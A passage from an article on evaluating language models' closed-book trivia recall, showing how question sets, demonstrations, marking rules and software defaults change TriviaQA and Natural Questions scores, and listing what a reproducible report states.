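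Some setup changes matter less. Between its two 2026 reports, DeepSeek changed how it ran two tests and gave new scores for the same two base models, Flash and Pro. On MultiLoKo, a multilingual test of local knowledge, it replaced exact match with a language-model judge. Flash's score rose from 42.2 to 42.6 and Pro's fell from 51.1 to 50.9. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, it increased the number of demonstrations from zero to between three and five, and both models gained 1.3 points. Using a judge made far less difference on MultiLoKo than replacing exact match did for InstructGPT, perhaps because a base model with five demonstrations already gives short answers in the expected form.

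### The same questions in other formats

Ai2 also tests models on a multiple-choice version of Natural Questions, which appears in the same table as the ordinary one. The format changes which models look best:

| Model | Written answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.4 | 72.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 37.4 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.7 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.8 | 74.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 32.6 | 69.4 |

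Qwen3 8B ranked seventh of the twelve models in Ai2's full table when it had to write the answer, but first when it could choose from a list. Olmo 3 7B did worse than its predecessor, OLMo 2 7B, on written answers but better on multiple choice. A model can sometimes choose correctly by ruling out the other options, so the multiple-choice score is weaker evidence that it can recall the fact.

Very small models get so few answers right that their exact-match scores are mostly noise. For them, Ai2 measures how much probability the model gives to the reference answer:

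bits per byte = −log₂ *P*(reference answer) ÷ bytes in the reference answer

Lower bits-per-byte scores are better. "Kate Mulgrew" has 12 bytes, so a model that assigns it a probability of 1 in 4,096, or 2⁻¹², scores 1 bit per byte. A model that assigns it 1 in 64 scores 0.5, even if both models would write a different name. This measure needs no stop rule and can show improvement before a model gets any answers right. It still depends on the wording of the answer key, because probability assigned to the actress's full name does not count.

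### One name, several question sets

Research papers add more variation because many test only a sample of the questions. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* uses 500 questions from TriviaQA's "no-context" validation set, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses 2,000. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses 5,000 from the unfiltered version. For a model that gets 70% right, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 500 questions, 2 with 2,000 and 1.3 with 5,000.

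"No-context" means only that the questions come without their documents. The label alone could refer to the Wikipedia, web, unfiltered or combined set, and scores on the Wikipedia and unfiltered sets can differ by about ten points.

A score labeled "HotpotQA" may not be a closed-book score. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* has two HotpotQA tests, and the one based on the original data gives the model eight paragraphs with each question, including both that it needs. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) also gives its models passages for Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

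### What evaluation software decides

Testers often use shared software, such as the widely used LM Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI, instead of writing their own. The tester chooses a model and a task, and the task's configuration file supplies any settings the tester doesn't specify. Two people who run the same task in the same version therefore start from the same defaults. If one changes the number of demonstrations or uses a newer version with a revised task, their scores may no longer be comparable.

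*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) is a good example of how to report such a test. The researchers wrote two new trivia tasks as configuration files and ran 30 models through version 0.4.11 of the harness. They report that they used no demonstrations, processed 16 questions at a time and ran each model once per condition. They also tested every model with and without its chat template, the hidden markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Instruction-trained models normally receive input with these markers and may behave differently without them, so a report on such models should specify whether the tester used the template.

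Ai2's Open Language Model Evaluation Standard (OLMES) is meant to make results comparable by fixing some of these choices in advance. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) uses OLMES for all its tests and lists prompt format, choice of demonstrations and score normalization as sources of variation that the standard controls. Results produced with OLMES can be compared with each other, but anyone comparing an OLMES score with a developer's own figure still has to check both setups.

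DeepSeek evaluates every model in a table with the same internal framework and settings. Readers can therefore compare DeepSeek-V4-Pro with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but they cannot reproduce either score without knowing the settings.

Custom marking rules can also hide important choices. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* accepts an answer if it matches an alias exactly or if a program finds the two strings at least 85% similar. This allows for spelling mistakes, but it would also accept "26 August 1910" for "27 August 1910", since 13 of the 14 characters match. When people checked 1,200 of the program's decisions, they put its rate of missed matches at 30.1% and its rate of false matches at only 1.3%. Incomplete alias lists caused 57% of the missed matches, and wordy answers caused 32%. If the program rejected 30% of correct answers, a model that answered 80% of the questions correctly would score about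 56%.

The temperature setting, which controls how random the model's word choices are, also affects accuracy. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* raised it in steps to 2.0, and some small models lost more than 60% of their accuracy. The researchers kept only 1,000 questions per dataset that each model had already answered correctly at temperature zero, so every model started at 100% and these figures are not normal benchmark scores.

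### A comparison from start to finish

Google reports a TriviaQA score of 85.5 for Gemma 3 27B. Meta's first LLaMA report lists 73.0 for LLaMA 65B, which is two years older and more than twice as large. Gemma therefore seems to recall more trivia, with a lead of 12.5 points.

Gemma had five demonstrations and LLaMA had 64. Meta also tested LLaMA with five demonstrations, and it scored 72.6. With five each, Gemma's lead is slightly larger, at 12.9 points.

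The choice of question set affects the score far more than the number of demonstrations. LLaMA scored 73.0 on the unfiltered development questions and 86.0 on the Wikipedia questions, both with 64 demonstrations. With five demonstrations, it would probably have scored about 85.6 on the Wikipedia questions. Google does not specify which questions it used for Gemma. If it used the Wikipedia questions, Gemma's lead over LLaMA disappears.

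The last difference is how answers were marked. Meta used exact match, while Google reports "accuracy" without giving its marking rule. If that rule was more lenient, Gemma's score is too high for a fair comparison. When people marked five systems' TriviaQA answers, the scores were on average 2 points higher than under word matching, and at most 5 points higher, so a correction of 2 to 5 points is a reasonable guess.

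| Adjustment, each added to the ones above | LLaMA 65B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as published | 73.0 | 85.5 | 12.5 |
| Five demonstrations for both | 72.6 | 85.5 | 12.9 |
| Wikipedia questions for both | about 85.6 | 85.5 | about 0 |
| Exact match for both, if Google's rule was lenient | about 85.6 | 80.5 to 83.5 | −5 to −2 |

The TriviaQA comparison depends mainly on which questions Google used, and the Natural Questions scores can help identify them. LLaMA 65B and Gemma 3 27B nearly tied on Natural Questions with five demonstrations, scoring 35.0 and 36.1. Models that differ a lot on TriviaQA usually differ on Natural Questions too. Chinchilla beat Gopher by about 7 points on both, and Gemma 3 27B beat Gemma 3 12B by 7.3 points on TriviaQA and 4.7 on Natural Questions. It would be surprising for Gemma 3 27B to lead LLaMA 65B by 13 points on TriviaQA but only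 1 on Natural Questions, so Google probably used the Wikipedia questions.

The published ranking therefore no longer holds. The two models seem to recall about equally many facts of this kind, which would still be a good result for the much smaller Gemma. This is uncertain because the models learned from different text, and one could be better at trivia. Google could settle the question by naming the version of TriviaQA it used.

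The same uncertainty affects DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score of 85.6. If the score is for the Wikipedia questions, this 1.6-trillion-parameter model from 2026 did no better on this test than LLaMA 65B did in 2023. If the score is for the unfiltered questions, the model did 13 points better.

### What a report needs to state

Another tester needs at least the following to reproduce a closed-book score:

1. The exact model, whether it is a base or instruction-trained model, and whether the tester used its chat template. If the model could reason in writing first, the report should also give the limit on that reasoning.
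2. The version of the benchmark, the split and the number of questions. "TriviaQA, unfiltered, development, 11,313 questions" is enough. For a random sample, the report also needs the random seed or a list of the questions.
3. The full prompt, including the demonstrations in order. If the demonstrations change from question to question, the report should explain how the tester chose them and from which questions.
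4. The temperature, the maximum answer length, the text that makes the model stop, and the number of runs.
5. The rule for extracting the answer and the rule for marking it, including the aliases and any similarity threshold. If a language model does the marking, its name, version and instructions belong here.
6. The evaluation software, its version and the name of the task, with any changes to the defaults.

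*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* meets most of these requirements in one paragraph. It gives the sample size, random seed, use of each model's chat template, decoding method, 400-token limit and matching rule, but does not make clear which of TriviaQA's no-context sets the 500 questions came from.

Developers could also publish the model's answer to every question, which for TriviaQA would be a small file. Other researchers could then score the answers under a different rule, or check whether a small lead is more than chance, without running the model again.
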